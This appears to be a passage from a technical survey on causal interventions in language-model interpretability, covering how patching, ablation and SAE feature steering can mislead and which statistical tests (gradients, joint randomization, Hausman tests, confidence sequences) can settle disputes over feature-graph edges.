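An edit can also mislead by creating an activation that never normally occurs in the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, if the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. They prove that some combination of this kind leaves the ordinary region unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such shifts in language models for three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions.

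Leaving the ordinary region does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. Their example of a harmful case is a small network with three ReLU units, whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. Each class has two ordinary activations. The edit adds the difference between the class averages to the activations of class B:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
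| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both cases of B into A, as intended, but in the first case it works through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. A researcher who saw only the output would think the edit had confirmed how the network recognises class A.

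Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) tested whether one can detect such cases in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so it stayed inactive until an edit pushed its input past that threshold. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits had depended on them.

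Checking how far an edited activation lies from ordinary ones didn't help identify misleading edits. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen had more success limiting later neurons to their usual range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but in the three larger models it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

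In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. This suggests that the most obvious failures are rare, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. None of these edits changed an SAE feature.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching one direction of an activation can activate an unused route even when patching the whole activation would not. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output therefore equals $x$, and the information travels through $h_3$ alone. The first unit varies but has no effect, while the second would have an effect but never varies.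 Now patch from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = 0$:

| Patched part | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

The last patch has the full effect without changing $h_3$. It takes the change in $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$, which is zero on ordinary inputs. Two rows show that this effect is an illusion. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only $h_2$, and patching $h_2$ alone has no effect either.

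Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, put this in a general form. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta),$$

and over a full set of perpendicular directions these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. In the example, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of 1, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of −1, and $h_3$ has an effect of 1. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

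This matters most for methods that learn which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. On the CausalGym benchmark, its median score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, which suggests that it comes largely from the training objective.

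Liu and Chen found that DAS also learns to use planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of its successes went through pathways that drove neurons out of range. Researchers disagree about how often unmodified models have such pathways. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using either the direction it would normally learn in Qwen2.5-7B or the main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range neurons. They call these 49 cases candidates because the model's true mechanism is unknown.

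SAE training doesn't optimise a feature's direction for its effect on the output, so single features should be less prone to this problem. But a researcher who searches tens of thousands of features for the one that steers best is also selecting for large effects.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice can change the result. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which adds false information. Spoofing can give later layers conflicting signals or make the model treat the prompt as a different one. To reduce it, they replace a component with the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

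"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small's recipient-naming task. Its own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. For the median component, this did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling (using the value from a random other prompt) and 33% as much as using the average. The constant contains no information about the prompt, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components wrong information. Most of the damage those methods measured therefore didn't come from losing the component's information.

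The choice of replacement value also affects results for whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the same circuit scored lower with resampled values than with averages. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation because removing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that rely on its usual output.

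The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows how the three methods differ. If a component has the value $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and $m$ is halfway between them, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

Suppose the average over the dataset is 2.2 and resampling happens to draw the value 4:

| $a$ | $a'$ | Dose from zero | Dose from the average | Dose from resampling |
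|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 1.8 | −10 | 1 | 10 |

On the first prompt, substituting the average nearly removes the signal that separates the two answers, while substituting zero reverses it at twice its original strength. On the second, the average changes nothing, and zero reverses the signal at ten times its original strength. None of the three methods makes an equally large edit on both prompts, so averaging the results combines the effects of very different edits.

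SAE features are less sensitive to this choice in one respect, because most of them are zero on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value. But setting one feature to zero can still produce an unusual combination of features. In text about a snake, zeroing the "snake" feature while a related "reptile" feature stays active may give later layers conflicting information.

Steering adds a fixed amount to an activation, so it needs no replacement value, but its effect still depends on the size of the edit. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, added different amounts to single neurons in Llama 3.2 while it translated English words into French. They sampled the neurons from the 16 predicted to help the correct word most. The effects did not grow in proportion to the edit, and editing some of the neurons lowered the correct word's score.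 Neurons in different layers also changed each other's effects.

### Steering one feature moves others

In a dictionary with more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Adding $\delta$ times one direction $d_j$ changes the reading along another direction $d_k$ by $\delta\,(d_k\cdot d_j)$. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, compare the output after such an edit with the output after an ideal edit that changes nothing else. Under a linear model of the features, part of their bound on the difference is proportional to

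$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}(d_k\cdot d_j)^2.$$

The Welch bound, a standard result that they cite, limits how small the overlaps can be. For $D$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, this sum averages at least $D/m - 1$ when $\delta = 1$. For the GPT-2 dictionary, with 32,768 features and 768 dimensions, the bound is about 42. If the overlaps are spread evenly, each unintended reading changes by only about 0.04, but the squares of these changes add up to about 42 times the squared change in the intended reading.

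In ordinary text, a feature's activation stays within a limited range, which also limits this interference. A large edit can increase the interference enough to cross a later feature's threshold. Suppose feature A never exceeds 3 in the recordings and has an overlap of 0.2 with feature B, and a later feature activates when its input along B's direction exceeds 1. At its strongest, A adds 0.6 to that input, so it can't activate the later feature on its own. Steering with A at 10 adds 2 and activates it. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15. If the regression found no edge from A, it described ordinary text correctly, and the steering result reflects the size of the edit.

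To make edits more isolated, Miller and colleagues trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping directions, then fine-tuned the model around it. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model correctly solved the same arithmetic problem, now about "Aquaman". A stronger penalty made such edits more isolated. But fine-tuning changes the model, so this method can't show what a feature did in the original model.

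### Lin and Liu's audit

Each failure in this section violates an assumption that a paper could have stated in advance. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely state such assumptions. They audited 30 papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, but the two coders used only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can hardly show whether a paper contains such a section. A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because it covered the main texts, although only one person did the coding. None of the ten had the section, though six discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so neither audit gives a rate for the whole field.

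Their main distinction is between validation and identification. Validation shows what changed when the researcher intervened, whereas identification explains why that change supports one mechanism over another. Lin and Liu judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered the first in place of the second, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. They list what common measurements leave untested:

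| Reported evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|
| Patching changes the output | The effect didn't come through a dormant or parallel pathway, and the circuit is complete |
| Steering with an SAE feature changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the network's own units, and the feature doesn't split into smaller ones |
| A learned direction produces the intended answers | Training found a real correspondence rather than a spurious one |
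| Ablating a concept has an effect, or has none | The concept sits in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

Lin and Liu propose five rules for papers, modelled on economics:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
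4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that the rules apply only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that the rules don't impose a particular causal framework and only require authors to state what their own interventions already require. The third is that the sections would become boilerplate, and in response they ask reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from empty ones. That reply is the weakest, given how often their own coders disagreed about what counted as disclosure. The fourth rule offers some protection, because a paper that lists an assumption must also show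 how it could be checked or how much depends on it.

### When can an intervention overrule a regression?

Requiring that ordinary text could produce the edited activation would rule out the most informative tests. Regression is least reliable when two features almost never vary separately, and an edit can separate them only by creating an unusual activation. Adding 1 to $H_1$ in the network with two identical coordinates separates them this way, and correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on $H_1$. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unusual activation is harmful depends on the claim. The edit supports a claim about what the output depends on, but a claim about how the network reaches its answers on ordinary text also requires later layers to work as they normally do.

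To show that an edge is false, an intervention has to measure the same effect as the coefficient. It should change the earlier feature by an amount that occurs in the recordings, keep the other features in that feature's layer fixed, and measure the later feature itself. If the later feature then doesn't change on individual prompts, and not only on average, we should trust the intervention over the regression.

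Showing that the regression missed an edge is harder, because spoofing, overlap and dormant pathways can all produce an effect even when it missed nothing. To count as evidence of a missed edge, the effect should appear when the edit is no larger than the feature's ordinary variation and when later neurons stay within their usual range. It should also keep its sign under other reasonable replacement values. If patching one direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation does, the excess is not evidence of a stronger edge.

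By these standards, where the small steering edits of Guo and colleagues disagree with their regression coefficients, the edits are the better guide to how steering will change a model's answer. They don't establish whether an edge between two neighbouring layers is correct.

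## Which interventions would settle a disagreement?

The edge from "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 of GPT-2 small to "-self" in layer 12 is a good test case because "spurious" could mean two things here. Yin and colleagues blame biased data and suggest that finding such a path could help someone reduce the bias by editing the model. That would work only if GPT-2 learned the link during its own training, so that hunger in a sentence does raise "-self". The edge would then describe GPT-2 correctly. If the link exists only in the 8,551 CoLA sentences used for the regression, the edge is false and the model has no such link to edit.

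Suppose the edge has a coefficient of 0.3. The tests below go roughly from cheap to expensive.

### The gradient on the same sentences

A gradient takes one backward pass per sentence, and for this edge the pass covers only one layer. To be comparable with the coefficient, it has to relate one sentence average to another. Let $f_\tau$ be the hunger feature at token $\tau$, and $g_t$ the "-self" feature at token $t$ before its threshold. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, an edit at one token raises the average of $f$ by one unit if it raises $f_\tau$ by $n$. To first order, the average of $g$ then changes by

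$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\ge\tau} n\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial f_\tau} = \sum_{t\ge\tau}\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial f_\tau}.$$

One backward pass from the sum of all the $g_t$ gives this number for every token $\tau$. Multiplying the result by each feature's direction gives the number for all 32,768 features in layer 11, so a single pass over the data checks every edge into "-self". The value before the threshold is the better target, because a ReLU feature that is off has zero slope even when its input is moving towards the threshold.

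If the gradient is near zero wherever a hunger word precedes other words, small changes in hunger have almost no influence on "-self", and the 0.3 must come from a correlated variable or from curvature. If the gradient averages about 0.3, GPT-2 did learn the link. If it is 0.9 on half the sentences and −0.3 on the other half, the average is still 0.3, but the diagram doesn't show that the influence depends on the sentence.

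Guo and colleagues suggest reporting three things for any such edit: the gradient estimate with an interval from held-out prompts, the terms that make up the difference between that estimate and the regression estimate, and the share of the edit that lies outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary.

### Refitting with what the regression left out

The gradient can show that a coefficient is wrong, but not which omission caused the error. A refit can help with that, and it needs only recordings. For the hunger edge, there are three obvious additions:

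- the inverse of the sentence length, $1/n$
- the 768 coordinates of the reconstruction error
- separate averages of the hunger feature for the tokens before and after the first "-self" word

If the coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.02 when $1/n$ is added to the regression, sentence length probably explains the original coefficient, and every other edge in the diagram needs the same correction. If it falls only when the reconstruction error is added, the layer-11 dictionary probably lacks a concept that matters for "-self". Such gaps are common. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one. If only the average for later tokens keeps its coefficient, the edge is false, because later tokens can't influence earlier ones.

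A refit is still a regression, so it shouldn't overrule the gradient. Its use is to find errors that affect many edges at once.

### Shifts of several sizes

A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes. To test larger ones, a researcher can add a multiple of the hunger direction at one token and rerun the network from there. Layers 1 to 11 are unaffected, so only layer 12 has to run again, and testing five multiples on 200 sentences takes less computation than 100 full runs.

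Shifting in both directions helps to separate slope from curvature. Suppose that a shift of $\varepsilon$ changes the later feature by $a\varepsilon + b\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the change by $\varepsilon$ gives $a + b\varepsilon$, which includes some curvature. The central difference,

$$\frac{g(+\varepsilon) - g(-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon} = a,$$

removes it. Guo and colleagues used this quantity in their small steering tests, which measured effects on the model's answer. The equivalent check on edges between SAE features remains to be done. A downward shift also makes sense only where the feature is active, since an SAE feature can't be negative.

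Larger shifts reveal thresholds. Suppose the input to "-self" is 0.4 below its threshold and each unit of hunger adds 0.3. Shifting hunger by 1 then leaves "-self" at zero, but shifting it by 2 takes the input 0.2 above the threshold. If hunger varies by 2 or more in ordinary sentences, the edge is real even though the smaller shift doesn't show it.

### Patching one path

Path patching shows which route carries an effect. An edge between neighbouring layers has no intermediate nodes in the diagram, but the network still has several routes between the two features. Since only attention moves information between tokens, the hunger feature at one token can affect the "-self" feature at a later token only through the 12 attention heads of layer 12, either directly or through the MLP acting on those heads' output.

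A researcher can give the edited hunger value to one head at a time while the others receive the original. The edit can change the information that the head copies or how strongly it attends to the hunger token. Patching the head's value and key vectors separately distinguishes these effects. This matters for comparisons with attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed and would miss the change in attention.

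For edges that skip layers, path patching isolates the direct effect, which a backup component could otherwise hide. Researchers have used path patching extensively on attention heads, but much less on pairs of SAE features.

### Randomizing many features at once

The tests so far change one feature at a time. In joint randomization, a researcher shifts all the candidate features together, each by its own random amount. For a prompt with activation $H$ and $p$ candidate features, the edited activation is

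$$H + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j\,d_j,$$

where the shifts $\delta_j$ have mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the shifts are small enough for the response to be linear, the output is

$$y = F(H) + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j(H)\,\delta_j,$$

where $\beta_j(H)$ is the effect per unit of feature $j$ on that prompt. The next step is to regress $y$ on the *shifts* instead of the recorded activations. A random number generator chose the shifts, so they are independent of the prompt and of each other, and

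$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\delta_j, y)}{s^2} = E[\beta_j(H)].$$

Each regression coefficient is now a causal effect, averaged over prompts. Hidden common causes still affect $F(H)$, but they only add noise because they are uncorrelated with the shifts. For the network with two identical coordinates, this regression gives the correct coefficients of 0 and 1.

### Does joint randomization save runs?

Take 100 features and 1,000 runs, each on a different prompt. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the output across unedited prompts, and let every shift be either $+s$ or $-s$. Testing one feature at a time leaves ten runs per feature. If the effects are the same on every prompt, each estimate has a standard error of

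$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32\,\frac{\sigma}{s}.$$

With joint randomization, all 1,000 runs help estimate every feature's effect. The standard error falls to about $0.032\,\sigma/s$, or $0.033\,\sigma/s$ after accounting for the regression estimating 100 coefficients together. One-at-a-time testing would need about 90,000 runs to match that.

But this calculation ignores an advantage that networks have over people. A researcher can run the same prompt without the edit and subtract the result, which removes $F(H)$ completely. What remains is

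$$F\Big(H + \sum_j\delta_j d_j\Big) - F(H) \approx \sum_j \beta_j(H)\,\delta_j.$$

The only uncertainty left in the linear range is that effects differ between prompts. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $\beta_j(H)$ across prompts, the same for every feature. A budget of 1,000 runs now pays for 500 pairs. One-at-a-time testing has five pairs per feature, for a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45\,\tau$. Joint randomization has 500 pairs for every feature, but each pair also contains noise from the other 99 features, whose effects vary between prompts too. The variance of the noise is about 100 times as large and so is the number of pairs, so the two cancel:

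| Comparison | One feature at a time | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| Edited runs on different prompts | $0.32\,\sigma/s$ | $0.033\,\sigma/s$ |
| Each edited run minus its unedited twin | $0.45\,\tau$ | $0.50\,\tau$ |

With $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, joint randomization reduces the standard error from 0.63 to about 0.07 when twins are unavailable. With twins, the standard error is 0.045 without joint randomization and 0.05 with it. Twins therefore reduce the error more in this case, and joint randomization doesn't help once they are available. If the effects don't vary between prompts, a single pair measures each one exactly.

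The total size of the edit is another drawback. Shifting 100 perpendicular features by $s$ each moves the activation ten times as far as shifting one. If every shift must be ten times smaller to keep the response linear, the advantage in the first row disappears as well.

### What joint randomization adds

In the linear range, a backward pass gives the same effects for less computation. Joint randomization is more useful where the response isn't linear, especially where features compensate for one another. Recall the network in which $b$ supplies whatever $a$ fails to deliver. Ablating $a$ alone has no effect on the output, but ablating $a$ when $b$ is already gone lowers it from 1 to 0. If a researcher ablates each of the two with a probability of one half, the average effect of $a$ is

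$$\tfrac12\times 0 + \tfrac12\times 1 = 0.5.$$

Including the product of the two ablation indicators in the regression then reveals that they back each other up.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a method of this kind called COAR. They remove random subsets of a network's components, record the output for the same input each time, and regress the output on which components were removed. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they used 100,000 random subsets, each containing 5% of the components. Their predictions for new random subsets had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real effects, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing components one by one.

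The test was easier for COAR because the new subsets were as large as the ones it was fitted on, whereas a single removal measures what a component does when everything else is intact. The comparison still shows that COAR's estimates and single-removal effects can differ greatly in a real network. Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2, using rows of the weight matrices or blocks of rows as components. Nobody seems to have done the same for edges between SAE features.

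How much the interactions matter varies. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested three groups of attention heads in combination and found that interaction terms added little to a model that simply summed the groups' effects. But Ernst and colleagues found interactions between neurons in different layers, so they choose edits by re-estimating the effects after each step instead of relying on one linear estimate at the start.

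With 32,768 features, there are more than 500 million pairwise products, so including them all would be impractical. A researcher would have to choose a small group of suspect features, such as ones with similar directions, and randomize only those.

### How many experiments identify a whole graph?

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find a complete causal graph. An experiment here means choosing which variables to randomize and then collecting enough data to know exactly which variables depend on which, so each experiment is a whole dataset rather than a single run. The result assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops.

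If each experiment can randomize only one of $N$ variables, finding the graph can take $N-1$ experiments. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, $\lfloor \log_2(N) \rfloor + 1$ experiments are enough, and the worst case requires that many.

The saving comes from testing many pairs in the same experiment. Randomizing one variable of a pair shows whether it influences the other, randomizing neither shows only whether the two are connected, and randomizing both shows nothing about the edge between them. Eight variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of the two variables. Variable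 7 is randomized in all three, so its incoming edges would remain uncertain. Adding a dataset without interventions resolves them, for a total of four experiments instead of seven.

For the 32,768 features of one GPT-2 dictionary, the two limits would be 32,767 and 16. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the case where an experiment can randomize at most $k$ variables, with $k$ less than half of $N$:

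$$\Big(\frac{N}{k} - 1\Big) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

With $k = 1{,}024$, this is 191 experiments.

In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines reduce the number of experiments to one by using soft interventions instead of hard ones. A hard intervention, such as ablation, sets a variable's value and so cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention, such as steering, adds to the value and leaves those causes in place. Soft interventions on different variables don't hide each other's effects, so a researcher can make them all in the same experiment.

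The three-variable network from earlier shows how this works. It has $x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + u$ and $y = 0.3\,x_1 + x_2$. Add independent random shifts $\delta_1$ to $x_1$ and $\delta_2$ to $x_2$, and let the network run. Regressing $y$ on the shifts gives 0.8 and 1.0, the two total effects, and regressing $x_2$ on $\delta_1$ gives 0.5. The direct effect of $x_1$ on $y$ follows:

$$0.8 - 0.5\times1.0 = 0.3.$$

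One set of runs recovers all three edges. If a researcher had set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to random values instead, the edge from $x_1$ to $x_2$ would have disappeared from the data.

Eberhardt and Scheines warn that soft interventions require more data for the same statistical power and don't break the correlation that a hidden common cause creates. In general, soft interventions can't distinguish some graphs with hidden causes from each other. The calculation above would still work if $u$ also influenced $y$, but only because it assumes that every relationship is linear.

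Such assumptions matter for one-at-a-time tests too. Pepinsky (2014), in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, points to a later result by Frederick Eberhardt that experiments on single variables identify a causal graph only with some extra assumption about the form of the relationships. Without one, identifying the graph takes many experiments that each intervene on many variables. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* describes two models that no experiment on the variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ can tell apart, though an experiment that also intervenes on $u$ and $v$ can. In a network, the reconstruction error could correspond to $u$ and $v$, and a researcher can edit it like any other part of the activation.

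These counts are less relevant to a transformer because most of the experiments serve to find the direction of edges, which the order of the layers already settles. Given that order, Eberhardt and colleagues' assumptions would even allow someone to find the graph from recordings alone. But their assumption that the dependencies in the data mirror the graph fails. When $H_1$ and $H_2$ are identical, $H_2$ adds no information once $H_1$ is known, just as if the output didn't depend on $H_2$. In a transformer too, independent shifts to many features can restore the missing variation in a single experiment.

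### A random shift further upstream

Eberhardt and Scheines also note that soft interventions closely resemble instrumental variables, which economists use when they can't set the cause directly. An instrumental variable is a random variable that changes the cause $x$ and affects the outcome $y$ only through $x$. In a network, it could be a random shift $z$ to an earlier layer. The network then computes the new value of $x$, so $x$ changes by an amount that its inputs can produce.

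Suppose a shift of one unit moves $x$ by 0.5 and $y$ by 0.35. If the entire change in $y$ passes through $x$, the effect of $x$ on $y$ is

$$\frac{0.35}{0.5} = 0.7.$$

But if 0.10 of the change in $y$ bypasses $x$, only 0.25 came through $x$, and the true effect is

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.10}{0.5} = 0.5.$$

The error is the bypass divided by the effect of the shift on $x$, so the same bypass of 0.10 causes a much larger error if the shift barely moves $x$. If the shift moved $x$ by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be too high by 2 instead of 0.2.

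The residual stream makes bypasses normal in a transformer. A shift at layer 8 stays in the stream, and layer 12 can read it directly as well as through the hunger feature in layer 11. Layers 9 to 11 may also turn the shift into other features that "-self" depends on. An upstream shift alone is therefore a poor instrument for estimating the hunger feature's effect on "-self".

Path patching blocks the bypass by running the network twice. The researcher runs it with the shift and saves the new value of $x$, then runs it again without the shift and inserts only that saved value. In the example, $y$ changes by 0.25 and the ratio is 0.5. This method edits $x$ directly, and the upstream shift only determines the size of the edit. It is still useful if the dispute is about whether an edit was realistic.

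An easier check is to use several upstream shifts in different directions. If the relationships are linear and nothing bypasses $x$, the shifts should give the same ratio. Ratios of 0.7 and 0.4 would show that at least one of these conditions fails, although equal ratios could still share a bias. Using random upstream shifts as instruments for SAE features is a proposal, not an established method.

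### Is the difference larger than sampling error?

A coefficient of 0.30 and an average interventional effect of 0.18 may differ only because both come from a limited number of sentences. Economists have a standard test for comparing an estimate that is precise but possibly biased with one that is less precise but more trustworthy. Jerry Hausman published it in 1978. If $b_R$ is the regression coefficient and $b_I$ the interventional effect, the test statistic is

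$$\frac{(b_I - b_R)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b_I - b_R)}.$$

If both estimate the same quantity, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

Hausman showed that when $b_R$ is the most precise estimate possible under its assumptions, the variance of the difference is simply $\mathrm{Var}(b_I) - \mathrm{Var}(b_R)$. That shortcut isn't safe for a feature diagram, because linearization error doesn't behave like the noise in the textbook model. The general formula is

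$$\mathrm{Var}(b_I - b_R) = \mathrm{Var}(b_I) + \mathrm{Var}(b_R) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_I, b_R).$$

Suppose the standard errors are 0.04 for the coefficient and 0.05 for the effect. If the two come from separate sets of sentences, the covariance is zero and the statistic is 3.5, which doesn't establish a difference. If they come from the same sentences and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the statistic is 8.5, which does establish one. A researcher can estimate the variance of the difference by repeatedly resampling the sentences with replacement and recomputing both numbers from each sample.

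Lasso's penalty shrinks every coefficient, which alone could make a coefficient differ from the interventional effect, so the coefficient should come from an unpenalised refit. The refit should also use new sentences, because an edge that stands out in one sample is often there partly by chance.

Even a clear result shows only that the two numbers differ, not which one is wrong or whether they estimate the same quantity. The size of the difference also matters, because no part of the network is exactly linear, so almost any edge would fail with enough sentences.

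### Stopping when the answer is clear

Researchers rarely fix the number of interventions in advance. They look at early results, run more tests where something seems odd, and stop when the picture looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid under these conditions, because each additional look is another chance for it to miss the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that solves this problem by covering the true value $\theta$ at every step together:

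$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 0.95.$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to interventions in neural networks. The method requires a score between 0 and 1 for each run. To test a disputed edge, each run could pick a random sentence and shift the earlier feature by a random amount within its normal range. The run would score 1 if the later feature moves in the predicted direction by at least half the predicted amount, and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the share of edits that meet this criterion.

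The simplest sequence depends only on the number of runs, and its intervals are wide. After 2,000 runs it reaches 0.07 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary interval that uses the same inequality and allows only one look. A better version works like a betting game. For every candidate value $m$ of the average score, start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each run by

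$$1 + \lambda_t\,(B_t - m),$$

where $B_t$ is the score and $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before seeing it. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Any $m$ for which it does reach 20 is ruled out. Suppose every run scores 1 and the bet is always one half. For $m = 0.9$, the capital grows by 5% per run and passes 20 after 62 runs. The simple sequence would need about 890 runs to reach the same conclusion.

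Asiaee found similar reductions in the number of samples needed on GPT-2 small. The model's task was to name the recipient, and the test restored circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads by copying their activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while the simple sequence needed 1,875.

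The method also allows a researcher to concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose two types of sentence are equally common, and the edge has an average score of 0.2 on one and 0.6 on the other, so the overall average is 0.4. If 80% of the tests use the second type, the plain average rises to 0.52. Weighting each score by how common its type should be, divided by how often the researcher chose it, corrects this:

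$$0.2\times\frac{0.5}{0.2}\times0.2 \;+\; 0.8\times\frac{0.5}{0.8}\times0.6 = 0.4.$$

Asiaee draws a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution so that no weight becomes huge. In an experiment with an image classifier, this kind of targeting took 131 samples instead of 64 to confirm that a simplified model was accurate, but it was more useful for finding failures.

To compare two explanations, Asiaee runs both on the same inputs and interventions and builds a confidence sequence for the difference in their scores. A researcher could compare a regression edge's predictions with a gradient's this way, and stop as soon as the sequence excludes zero. Testing many edges requires wider intervals. Dividing the 5% error rate among 32,768 edges roughly doubles the width of a simple fixed-sample interval, a modest increase for so many tests.

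*Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Noncompliance* (2025) extends the idea to instrumental variables. It gives confidence sequences for experiments that adjust the random assignment as they go. In principle, these would cover upstream shifts chosen in response to earlier results.

A confidence sequence's guarantee covers only the average over the stated mix of interventions. In the image classifier, one simplified model agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also says that the method addresses estimation, not identification. It can show that an effect is not due to chance, but not that the effect travelled along the disputed edge.

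### From the pattern to the test

Most disputes need only a few of these tests, and the pattern of disagreement usually suggests which ones. In the last column, "tried" means that researchers have used the test on language models, though rarely on edges between SAE features.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large coefficient, gradient near zero on every sentence | A correlated variable that the regression omits | Refit with sentence length, reconstruction error and other positions, then confirm with a small shift | Gradients, shifts and other positions tried; refit with the error is a proposal |
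| Gradient near zero, but a larger shift within the normal range has an effect | Threshold or other curvature | Shifts of several sizes in both directions | Tried for effects on answers |
| Coefficient near zero, strong gradients with opposite signs | The influence depends on the prompt | Separate gradients for each prompt | Tried |
| Coefficient changes greatly between refits | Near-copies that rarely vary separately | Gradient, or joint randomization of the copies | Gradients tried; joint randomization tried on weights and heads |
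| Real coefficient, but ablation has no effect | Compensation, or routes that cancel | Path patching, or ablating suspected backups together | Tried on attention heads |
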